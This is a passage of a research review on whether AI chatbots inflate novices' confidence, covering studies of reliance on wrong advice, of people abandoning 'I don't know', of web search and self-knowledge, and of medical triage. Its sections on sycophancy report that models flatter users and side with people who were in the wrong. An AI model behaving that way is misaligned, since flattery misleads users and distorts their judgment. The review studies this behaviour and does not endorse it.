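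In Study 3, about half of the participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other participants. They did not reject good advice more often, so they were being more selective. They also did better without the chatbot, getting 64% right instead of 42%. Wrong advice still lowered their accuracy to 46%, a drop of about 19 points, compared with about 12 points for the unrewarded group.

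People in Study 3 got money and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them had the effect. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback by itself. People answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot told to argue for one option. For some people it always argued for the right answer, for others half the time, and for others never. When people found out after each conversation whether their answer was right, they relied on the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and on the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, which Jones and colleagues treat as equal.

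People in these experiments relied heavily on the AI at first and relied on it less only after they saw evidence of errors. A novice with a medical or legal question may not see such evidence for months, if ever.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

Admitting ignorance may be the best protection a novice has, but Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people declined to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in *Momo*. All of them could decline to answer, and some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong because online text seldom covers such details.

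In Study 1a, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The AI tool had failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so Study 1b used recorded answers from the model instead. The gap between the groups was larger, at 44% and 3%. The later studies also recorded how many answers were right and paid half of the participants for accuracy.

| | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
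|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Only Study 2 measured people's confidence. Without AI or payment, mean confidence was 29.6 out of 100 and 28% of answers were right, so on average people's confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With AI, mean confidence was 75.9 and 10% of answers were right. Besides supplying guesses where people had no answer, the AI led them to give wrong answers to some questions they would have got right on their own. Even the remaining 10% was partly luck, since one of the 18 recorded replies says that the turtle is green, which the researchers' answer key accepts.

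Press accounts combine figures from different studies. The falls from 36% and 44% in the share of questions declined come from people who never rated their confidence. In the study that collected ratings, people without AI declined only 17% of the questions. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking people to rate their confidence encouraged guessing. They write in their abstract that confidence "nearly doubled", which fits the paid groups (37.7 without AI, 73.5 with it), but in the unpaid groups it was about two and a half times as high with AI.

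The payment was 10 cents for a right answer, minus 10 cents for a wrong one and nothing for declining. If p is the chance of being right, the expected gain from answering is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents,

so answering makes sense only when p is above one half. People with AI were right far less often than that and would have done best to decline nearly everything. At these rates, the average paid participant with AI in Study 2 stood to lose about 38 cents over the six questions, and one without AI about 7 cents.

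With payment, people asked for advice less often (in Study 3, on 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3), and in all three studies people with AI got more answers right. But people with AI still rarely said "I don't know". Even in Study 3, which reminded people of the stakes before every question, they declined to answer only 8% of questions. Their confidence also barely changed, at 73.5 instead of 75.9. Payment had a modest effect on declining, and it was about the same size with and without AI, although the researchers had predicted that AI would weaken it.

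In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically beside each question, much as an AI summary appears above search results. The results barely differed from those of Study 3, where people had to ask for the advice. Displaying an answer was enough to make people stop declining to answer, so AI advice may also affect people who never open a chatbot.

The experiments are evidence about the second premise, that confidence rises more than results do. They provide little evidence about the third, that people become more confident in their own knowledge, because participants may have trusted the AI while still thinking they knew little about film.

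### Flattery as a source of conviction

A chatbot can also raise confidence by agreeing with the user. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery by an AI "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

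Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. People who got flattering replies rated themselves 2.04, 1.53 and 1.04 points higher across the three experiments than people who got critical ones, on a seven-point scale of how far they were "in the right". They were also less willing to apologize or make amends. They judged the replies to be better, trusted the chatbot more, and often described it as objective or fair. People rated a reply lower when they believed it came from an AI rather than a human, but it influenced them just as much.

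The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism lowering people's conviction rather than flattery raising it. Being convinced that one was right in a quarrel also differs from believing that one is competent, although the two can be hard to separate in a dispute with a lawyer or an insurer. ChatGPT allegedly gave Graciela Dela Torre this kind of agreement when she asked whether she had been "gaslit".

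Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied the effects of AI agreement on a task with a right answer. Their 557 participants had to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 (all three numbers must be even). In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and said how sure they were, and then an AI agent running GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence.

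Their explanation does not need the user to be biased or gullible. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the rule is "even numbers rising by two" or "any even numbers", and suppose for simplicity that 10 sequences fit the narrow rule and 100 fit the broad one. The user guesses the narrow rule, and the chatbot obligingly offers 8-10-12. If the chatbot were picking at random from all valid sequences, this would be strong evidence, because such a sequence is ten times as likely under the narrow rule. By Bayes' rule, the user's belief in the narrow rule should rise from 50% to

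(1/10) / (1/10 + 1/100) = 91%.

But the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it fit the guess, so the sequence is no evidence that the guess is right. A user who guessed the broad rule would usually see a sequence that ruled out the narrow rule and become surer of the broad one. Averaged over both kinds of user, belief in the narrow rule stays at exactly 50%, so the group learns nothing even though each user becomes more certain.

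The experiment supported this. When the AI showed random even-number sequences, 29.5% of people found the rule. With the unmodified chatbot, 5.9% did, similar to the 8.4% with a version told to confirm people's guesses. The unmodified chatbot also inflated confidence about as much as the versions designed to be agreeable. More people dropped out of the random-sequence group than the confirming group before giving a final confidence rating (16% compared with 2%), so the comparison of confidence is less reliable than the comparison of how many people found the rule.

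Two other experiments support the third premise more directly than the film questions do, because they come closer to measuring people's belief in themselves. Batista and Griffiths describe work by Rathje and colleagues in which people rated themselves as more intelligent and more often "better than average" after talking with an agreeable chatbot, although the conversation had not made them more intelligent. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone. Feedback reduced this effect but did not remove it.

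### Would more accurate chatbots solve the problem?

Shaw and Nave gave their chatbot hidden instructions, and Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their model could not answer. They did this to separate people's reaction to advice from the quality of the advice, so the gap between 76% confidence and 10% accuracy should not be read as an estimate of what happens in ordinary use. In July 2026, the researchers put the film questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three got the question about Monica's car wrong but often answered the others correctly. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. If they do, giving an answer instead would be much harder to call a mistake.

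Shaw and Nave's figures give a rough idea of how much accuracy matters. If the chatbot in Study 1 had been right a share p of the time, its users would have got about

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p)

percent of the puzzles right. Suppose their confidence had stayed at 77%, which is plausible given how little it responded to errors. They would then have been less overconfident than people working alone whenever p was above about two-thirds. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, overconfidence would have been about 8 points, compared with about 20 for people without one. This fits the Aalto result, where GPT-4o was right 68% of the time and overestimation hardly changed.

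The stakes were also small, at 10 cents. A patient deciding whether to stop a medicine has much more to lose and may check the advice elsewhere. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that larger stakes might close more of the gap. But their results suggest that money alone helps only a little, and high stakes do not provide the quick feedback that helped people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

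The main reply to the argument from better models is that rarer errors may be harder to catch. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues this because human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, and it cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same tendency to miss rare targets among people labeling images. In one of its studies, when only 10% of the images contained the target, combining more people's judgments made misses more common, which happens when the typical person misses the target more often than not. This evidence is about spotting things in images, which is a different task from reading a chatbot's answer.

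Jones and colleagues have more direct evidence. Some of their participants had four conversations with a chatbot that was right each time, and saw proof that it was right. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot gave 24 of these participants arguments for a false answer. Their confidence moved toward that answer by about 46 points, about the same as the average for everyone whose chatbot had a perfect record. The group is small, but the chatbot's record of accuracy did not help them notice its first error.

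A more accurate AI can do less damage in total even if its errors are harder to catch. If a chatbot makes 20 errors in 100 answers and its users catch 8, 12 get through, but if a better one makes 2 and its users catch neither, only 2 get through. A better AI leaves people worse off only if they also stop contributing what they know. This seems to have happened in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés. According to the summary published by the Innovation Growth Lab, recruiters with higher-quality AI recommendations assessed the applications less accurately than those with lower-quality ones, spent less time on them, and more often simply took the AI's choice. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. Novices have less expertise to contribute, so they may lose less than professionals when they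 stop checking, but they are also less able to recognize the errors that remain.

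## Mistaking the AI's knowledge for one's own

Most experiments so far asked people how sure they were of answers they had produced with AI help. These experiments cannot test the third premise, that the extra confidence is in one's own knowledge. To test it, researchers have to ask people what they could explain or solve alone, and then have them try.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found a way to do this with everyday objects. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and used it to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as can openers and zippers. Then they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of these things work. After that they answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism,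 read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

People rated their understanding higher before they tried to explain something than after. They overestimated themselves more on mechanisms than on facts such as capital cities, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. This is probably because people notice at once when they don't know a capital city, but can mistake familiarity with zippers for knowing how they work until they have to explain what the slider does to the teeth. Many medical and legal questions are also about mechanisms, such as why two drugs interact.

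The drop in ratings is a difference between two self-ratings, so it doesn't prove that the second is right. Psychologists also disagree about what causes it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing its mechanism. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. On this view, the first rating is a fair answer to an easier question about how to use the thing. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered experiments in which trying to explain one phenomenon, such as a zipper, led people to report knowing less about an unrelated one, such as how snow forms. So part of the drop is a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap.

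### What web search does to people's view of themselves

In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported nine experiments on whether searching the web makes people feel that they know more. In the basic design, one group looked up explanations online, such as why golf balls have dimples, while another group worked without the internet. Both groups then rated how well they could answer questions in six other areas, which the British Psychological Society notes were unrelated to the searches. The searchers rated themselves higher. PsyPost's *Searching the Internet inflates estimates of internal knowledge* (2015) describes a control experiment that gave both groups the same web text but had only one group search for it. The searchers still rated themselves higher, so the information itself can't have caused the difference.

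One weakness of these ratings is that someone who says they could answer a question about the weather may be assuming they'd have their phone. Adrian Ward dealt with this in 2021 by asking people to predict how well they would do on a later test without the internet. *We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge* (Reynolds, 2021) explains that people who had used Google made higher predictions but did no better on the test. The effect disappeared when people wrote down their own answers before searching.

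Ward also tested whether people forget where an answer came from. Participants looked up answers with either Google or Wikipedia, then saw 70 questions, 50 old and 20 new. For each, they said whether they had answered it from their own knowledge or from the internet. According to PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*, Google users identified the source less accurately than Wikipedia users and more often credited their own memory with something they had found online.

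Other researchers have repeated parts of this work with mixed results. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) again found, in four experiments, that people who searched for explanations rated their own explanatory ability higher than did people who only read the same explanations. It is less certain that the effect spreads to unrelated subjects. In a two-phase experiment with 184 people, internet access led participants to overestimate themselves on the questions they could use it for, but had no effect on a second, unrelated set.

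The effect can also be small. In *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, Mattes and Pieschl (2022) had 166 people write explanations of things such as how tornadoes form, with and without the internet, and had independent raters score them. Before writing, people overestimated the quality of their answer by 0.60 points with the internet and 0.25 points without it, on a scale that went up to 7. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it reached the usual threshold for statistical significance only because the researchers used a one-sided test (p = 0.031).

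A related and much-cited finding has replicated less well. Researchers had reported in *Science* that hard questions make people think of computers. One replication attempt failed in 2018, and *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions* describes a later one that also did not find the effect. These failures don't refute Fisher or Ward, because the *Science* finding concerns what comes to mind when people face a hard question, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on any single result in this field.

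The gap between searchers and non-searchers may also come partly from non-searchers rating themselves lower than usual after struggling through a quiz without Google. *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings* reports two experiments in which a hard general-knowledge test led people to lower their estimates of their own knowledge, intelligence and memory. This effect can't explain the results of the experiments in which the comparison group read the same explanations, or of the one that compared Google with Wikipedia, because nobody in those had to struggle without help.

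### Explaining a subject after asking a chatbot

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as AI makes answers easier to get, because people tend to believe they "know" whatever they can easily look up. At least one experiment has tested this with the rate, explain and rate-again procedure. In *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, Aslanov and Felmer (2025) gave 102 university students four questions, such as how zippers work. The researchers had prepared an explanation for each with ChatGPT-4.5. One group got the explanations by questioning a customized ChatGPT, which returned the prepared text. A second group read the same text on a screen without knowing its origin, and a third got nothing. The students then rated how good an explanation they could give, wrote one, and rated it.

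The chatbot group's ratings dropped the most, falling 0.54 points more on the 7-point scale than those of the students who read the text (p = 0.030) and 0.90 points more than those of the students who got nothing. The chatbot group also wrote shorter explanations than the readers. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, the preprint on the same experiment, reports that their explanations were also less accurate.

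This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the third premise, but it has some limitations. Each group had only about 34 students. The readers didn't know that an AI had written their text, so the difference could come from knowing the source rather than from having a conversation with it. A large drop between the two ratings could mean that students had expected too much of themselves, or that they wrote a poor explanation and recognized it. Since the chatbot group did write worse explanations, some of their drop was probably accurate self-criticism. The experiment also had no web-search group, so it doesn't show whether chatbots are worse than Google in this respect.

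*Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (Lepennetier, Fleury and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker effect when it measured the illusion of knowledge as the gap between how well students thought they had learned and how well they did on a test. Engineering and computer-science students learned how wind turbines work from either an 18-page PDF or a conversation with an AI. The gap showed only a hint of a difference between the groups on memory questions, and no difference on questions that asked students to apply what they had learned. By contrast, *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) found that students who used a standard chatbot felt they understood a lot but had learned the least.

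### Predicting a test without the AI

Other experiments let people practice with or without AI, then compare the score they expect when working alone with the score they get. This design fits the third premise well because the question is clearly about the person's own competence. Four such experiments had four different results.

| | Task | What AI users believed about their unaided scores | How they did without AI |
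|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | School mathematics | Did not notice that they had done worse | 17% worse than students who never had AI |
| Ballotti | Introductory statistics | Expected lower scores than students without AI | Worse |
| *Designing Against Deskilling* | Fractions | Misjudged their scores by about as much as people without AI | 62% right, against 65% |
| *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* | An unfamiliar technical topic | Guessed nearly the same score as students without AI | 3.9 points better after a week |

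Bastani and colleagues ran the field experiment that people cite most often in support of the third premise. According to *Designing Against Deskilling*, students who had practiced with the plain version of GPT-4 did not recognize the decline in their later exam performance. These students may well have been overconfident, but that doesn't mean the chatbot raised their confidence. AI can make people overconfident by reducing what they learn without changing how well they expect to do. Suppose two students both expect 60% on an exam. One practiced alone and gets 60%, while the other practiced with a chatbot and gets 50%. The second student is overconfident by 10 points, even though both had the same expectation.

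People can also fail to notice that they have learned more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. About half of them could use AI. Everyone then took a test without help, and another a week later. The AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test and 3.9 points higher on the second. Both groups guessed nearly the same score, and guessed too low, so the AI group underestimated themselves slightly more.

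AI access also improved the first essays, which graders rated about a third of a standard deviation higher. But students' ratings of how skilled or effective they felt rose by only 0.06 points on a scale from 0 to 10, well within the range of chance. This suggests that they did not credit themselves with the improvement.

How much the students learned seems to have depended on how they used the AI. Of those who used it, 61% mainly had it explain things, 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. The 9% who had it do the work handed in the best essays, 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. When they wrote without help a week later, they scored slightly below the students who had never had AI, while those who had asked for explanations scored somewhat above. This is only suggestive, because the 9% amounts to fewer than ten people and students chose how to use the AI. Those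 few are still the most worrying group, because their essays gave them the most flattering and least reliable picture of their own ability.

In a doctoral thesis at East Texas A&M University, Ballotti had students watch a statistics lecture and then work on practice problems with constant access to AI, delayed access or none. Before the test, they estimated how well they would do on it without help. Students with constant access gave lower estimates than those without AI, while those with delayed access did not. Practicing with AI also harmed test results. Ballotti had expected AI to make students overconfident, and earlier research had suggested that people mistake success with help for their own ability. One possible reason for the lower estimates is that watching an AI solve problem after problem reminds students of what they can't do.

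*Designing Against Deskilling* reports the largest of the experiments that asked for a prediction before the test. Participants practiced ten fraction problems and then predicted how many of six test problems they would solve alone. During practice, people with an ordinary AI assistant got 77% right, compared with 68% for people without one. If they had taken the extra nine points as a sign of their own skill, they should have overestimated their test scores more than other people did. Instead, people in every group underestimated their scores by similar amounts.

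That result may not carry over to everyday chatbot use. The participants knew that the test would not allow AI, and they saw the correct solution after every practice problem, so they could judge how well they were doing. The assistant gave hints unless someone asked for the whole answer, and people with the ordinary version asked for it on only 18% of the problems. Someone who pastes an insurer's letter into ChatGPT gets a full answer without asking for one and has no correct solution to compare it with.

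These experiments do not support the third premise as a general claim about chatbots. People's beliefs about what they can do alone seem to change little after they use AI, so how wrong those beliefs are depends mostly on whether the AI helped or hindered their learning. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that people who have just read a chatbot's explanation think they could reproduce it, then find that they can't.

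### Why people might take the credit

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and the experiments allow some of them to be told apart.

One possible explanation is that people mistake the ease of reading fluent text for a grasp of the subject. Koch describes an experiment in which Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people explanations from a language model. Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is evidence that fluency affects trust in the answer, but Koch's claim that people also upgrade their view of their own understanding is a conjecture. Fluency also can't explain why Aslanov and Felmer's chatbot group dropped further than the group who read identical text, or the results of the web experiments in which searchers and readers saw the same explanations.

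People got the text in different ways in those cases, so a second version of the idea is that getting an answer easily feels like remembering it. Ward favors this explanation. Texas McCombs' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are* describes how constant connection to online knowledge blurs the line between what people remember and what is on the internet, and Ward points to the speed of search as a reason. Colombatto and colleagues cite work by Stone and Storm in which people used the speed of an internet search to judge how well they would later recall the information themselves.

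Lew and Flanagin (2024) studied the feeling of knowing, the sense that an answer is in one's memory even if one can't produce it yet. Searching the web raised this feeling, which in turn raised people's belief in their ability to find information. That belief may well be justified. People with a stronger feeling of knowing also thought that they had better memories and would do better in future. Those beliefs are harder to justify, although this part of the finding is a correlation. Flanagin and Lew (2023) treat confidence in one's thinking, memory and ability to search as separate parts of "cognitive self-esteem". Greater confidence in one's ability to search is not the overconfidence that the third premise describes.

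Saved effort is another possible explanation, because people who hand a problem to a chatbot don't find out how hard it is. Ward's result with people who wrote their own answers before searching fits this, since trying first would have shown them what they didn't know. But effort can't be the whole explanation. People who searched or questioned a chatbot did more work than people who were simply handed the text, yet they had a more inflated view of their own knowledge.

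People misjudge how much they rely on AI and how much it helps them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people used AI on simple tasks more often than people predicted, and found no evidence that it saved them time or effort. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* cites a study by Becker and colleagues in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had been 19% slower. Someone who underestimates how often they use AI could easily overestimate how much they did themselves, though neither study tested this.

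The last mechanism is confusion over who produced an idea. Ward's memory test is strong evidence that this happens with Google, but the evidence on chatbots points the other way. Colombatto and colleagues found that people who received advice from GPT-4 became more confident in the AI, which they interpret as a sign that people gave it at least some of the credit. People may remember a chatbot's contribution more easily than a search engine's because a chatbot replies under its own name in a conversation. That would help less when an AI summary appears on a search page or an AI edits a person's own draft. Repeating Ward's memory test with chatbots, AI search summaries and AI editing would be a fairly inexpensive way to test this.

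Mattes and Pieschl suspected that people overrate their explanations, wherever the answer comes from, because they don't know what a good explanation contains. They tested this by showing participants the raters' scoring guide, which gave the top score only to answers that included all the important elements and showed how they depend on each other. People then judged their explanations more accurately, and were about right on average when they used the internet, but the explanations themselves did not improve. A novice with a legal question is like the people without the guide. They may recognize every sentence in ChatGPT's answer without knowing that it should also have mentioned a filing deadline.

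### Should the person and the tool count as one?

All of this assumes that the person's own knowledge is what matters. A critic could reply that nobody calls an accountant overconfident for relying on a spreadsheet. If a chatbot is always available, perhaps we should judge the competence of the person and the tool together. In that case, someone who feels more capable after getting access to a chatbot is right.

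Lew and Flanagin open with a well-known philosophical version of this argument. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers argued that the mind can extend beyond the skull. They described Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so a museum's address written there is among his beliefs even before he looks it up.

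Clark and Chalmers attached conditions to this. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, and automatically trusts what he finds there. He also accepted each entry at some point in the past, which is why it's there. A chatbot on a phone could meet the first two conditions. Many users seem to meet the third, but automatic trust is more dangerous when somebody else wrote the answer, and it is close to what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. Chatbots fail the fourth condition. A user who asks whether two drugs are safe together has never accepted the answer before, so reading it is more like being told by a stranger than remembering. *The Internet as Cognitive Enhancement* similarly objects that people who say the internet makes us smarter often treat information as if it were knowledge.

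The critic can drop the philosophy and still argue that what matters is whether the problem gets solved, which is reasonable for many tasks. But even by this standard, the people in the Aalto experiments were overconfident, because they overrated the scores they had achieved *using* ChatGPT. Ward's participants predicted how they would do *without* the internet, so they can't have been counting it as part of themselves.

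The argument is weakest when the tool is wrong or absent. Suppose a chatbot answers a share p of questions correctly. When it is wrong, its user notices and finds the right answer with probability c. On a share u of occasions the user has no access to it and is right with probability s. If the user never rejects a correct answer, they will be right

(1 − u) × (p + (1 − p) × c) + u × s

of the time. Shaw and Nave's participants corrected 20% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, so let c be 0.2. Let the chatbot be right 90% of the time, and let the user be without it on one occasion in ten, when they are right 30% of the time. With the chatbot they are right 92% of the time, and over all occasions 86%. Someone who says "I get these right about nine times out of ten" is nearly correct.

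But this person is right only 20% of the time when the chatbot is wrong and 30% of the time when it is absent, so they overestimate their accuracy by 60 or 70 points in the cases that depend on their own judgment. If the chatbot improves and p rises to 0.99, they will be right more than 99% of the time with it but no more often without it, and their belief that they are good at this will be even harder to shake.

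Both c and s depend on what the person knows without the AI, and both can get worse as the person uses the AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites a study of experienced endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera, who found fewer growths when working without AI after months of working with it. An endoscopist who counted the AI's detections as part of their own skill would have had no reason to expect this decline.

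Whether people gain or lose skill may also depend on how skilled they already were. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* cites research by Autor and colleagues on patent lawyers who used an AI drafting assistant. After using it, senior lawyers did better work on their own, but junior lawyers did not.

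## Medical questions

The fourth premise is that AI makes novices overconfident specifically in medicine, law, finance and biology. Researchers have run large medical experiments with members of the public, but most of these experiments measured how well people did with a chatbot, not how well they thought they had done.

### The Oxford trial

In the best-known study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 adults in the UK responded to written medical scenarios as if they were the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, and four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.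 They also named every condition that had influenced their choice, and their answer counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website, so it is close to an internet-only control. Each group gave 600 answers.

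| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

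The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ detectably in their choice of care. Participants overall chose correctly 43% of the time, about twice as often as guessing would, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

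On the project's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment than with AI. The trial supports this for naming conditions but not for choosing care. Choosing care is arguably more important, since a doctor will make their own diagnosis once the patient arrives.

### Where the conversations broke down

The models could answer correctly on their own, so the errors arose in their exchanges with participants, as in the biology trials, where novices also did worse than the AI alone. Some of the errors came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the first message left out important information. Only seven of those 16 users supplied more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow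 questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which left the chatbot little room to suggest anything else.

Two people using GPT-4o were given the headache scenario, which describes bleeding on the brain. Both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of a brain bleed, and a doctor would have asked about it. Even without that detail, the advice to lie down was poor, because the other symptoms also fit meningitis. A novice has no way of knowing that sudden onset matters so much, and the reply gave the first person no reason to suspect they had left out anything important.

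Participants also missed correct answers that the chatbots had given them. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but only about half that share of participants named one at the end. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Two of the 30 seem to have judged the advice by how human it sounded. One of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

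Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, entered complete accounts by real patients into ChatGPT themselves, so incomplete descriptions could not explain the results. They showed ChatGPT's answers to 299 people without medical training. Before reading the answer, 54.8% chose the right level of care, and afterwards 54.2% did. Among another 301 people, who saw the verdict of Ada, a symptom-checking app, the share rose from 53.2% to 64.5%, so novices can evidently use good advice.

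ChatGPT may not have helped partly because it had little advantage over laypeople. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that language models chose the right level of care in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases, compared with 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople.

### How sure people were

The Oxford trial was designed to measure competence, but Bean and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were. A supplementary figure reports their confidence in their choice of care. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 were about as confident as the control group, and users of Command R+ were less confident. Participants tended to be more confident when they were right.

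Since the groups also chose the right care about equally often, the chatbots do not seem to have made people any more overconfident about urgency than a web search did. This is the most direct evidence on the second premise in medicine, and it goes against the premise. But Bean and colleagues compared the groups' confidence with each other's, not with their accuracy, so everyone may have been overconfident. The figure also doesn't cover confidence in the conditions people named. Chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming conditions, so equal confidence there would have meant they were more overconfident.

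GPT-4o users made no better choices than the control group, but they were more likely to say they would recommend language models to family and friends for medical questions. They seem to have thought more highly of the tool without becoming more confident in their own answers.

Studies that measured both accuracy and confidence have mostly used medical students, who are not novices. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, nearly all of the 68 students used Google, and half also had a language model. Those with the model had the correct diagnosis among their top five 91% of the time, compared with 47% for the others, and their average confidence was 7.0, compared with 6.1. Overconfidence would normally fall when accuracy rises this much and confidence rises only modestly. In *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence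 among medical students*, an ordinary Google search also raised both, improving accuracy from 64% to 76% and confidence from 4.9 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale.

### Trust in poor answers

Unlike those students, novices may not know enough to recognize a good answer. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap. GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answered the same questions, and four physicians sorted its answers into high and low accuracy. Then 96 people rated a mixture of doctors' and GPT-3's answers without knowing who had written them.

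| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People judged the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. According to the paper's abstract, they also showed a high tendency to follow harmful advice and to seek unnecessary care. But their intentions to do either did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer, so the experiment does not show that poor AI advice changes what people intend to do.

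The label "low accuracy" was also loose, because an answer received it if three physicians said "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate and the fourth said "yes". Some of these answers may therefore have contained nothing that any physician called wrong. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing which was which, they found no significant difference in accuracy, so trusting both about equally was not an obvious mistake.

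The same researchers asked another 98 people to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. Participants were right about half the time, no better than chance, yet rated their confidence at about 3.9 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They showed overprecision and no metacognitive sensitivity, though they were judging authorship, not medicine.

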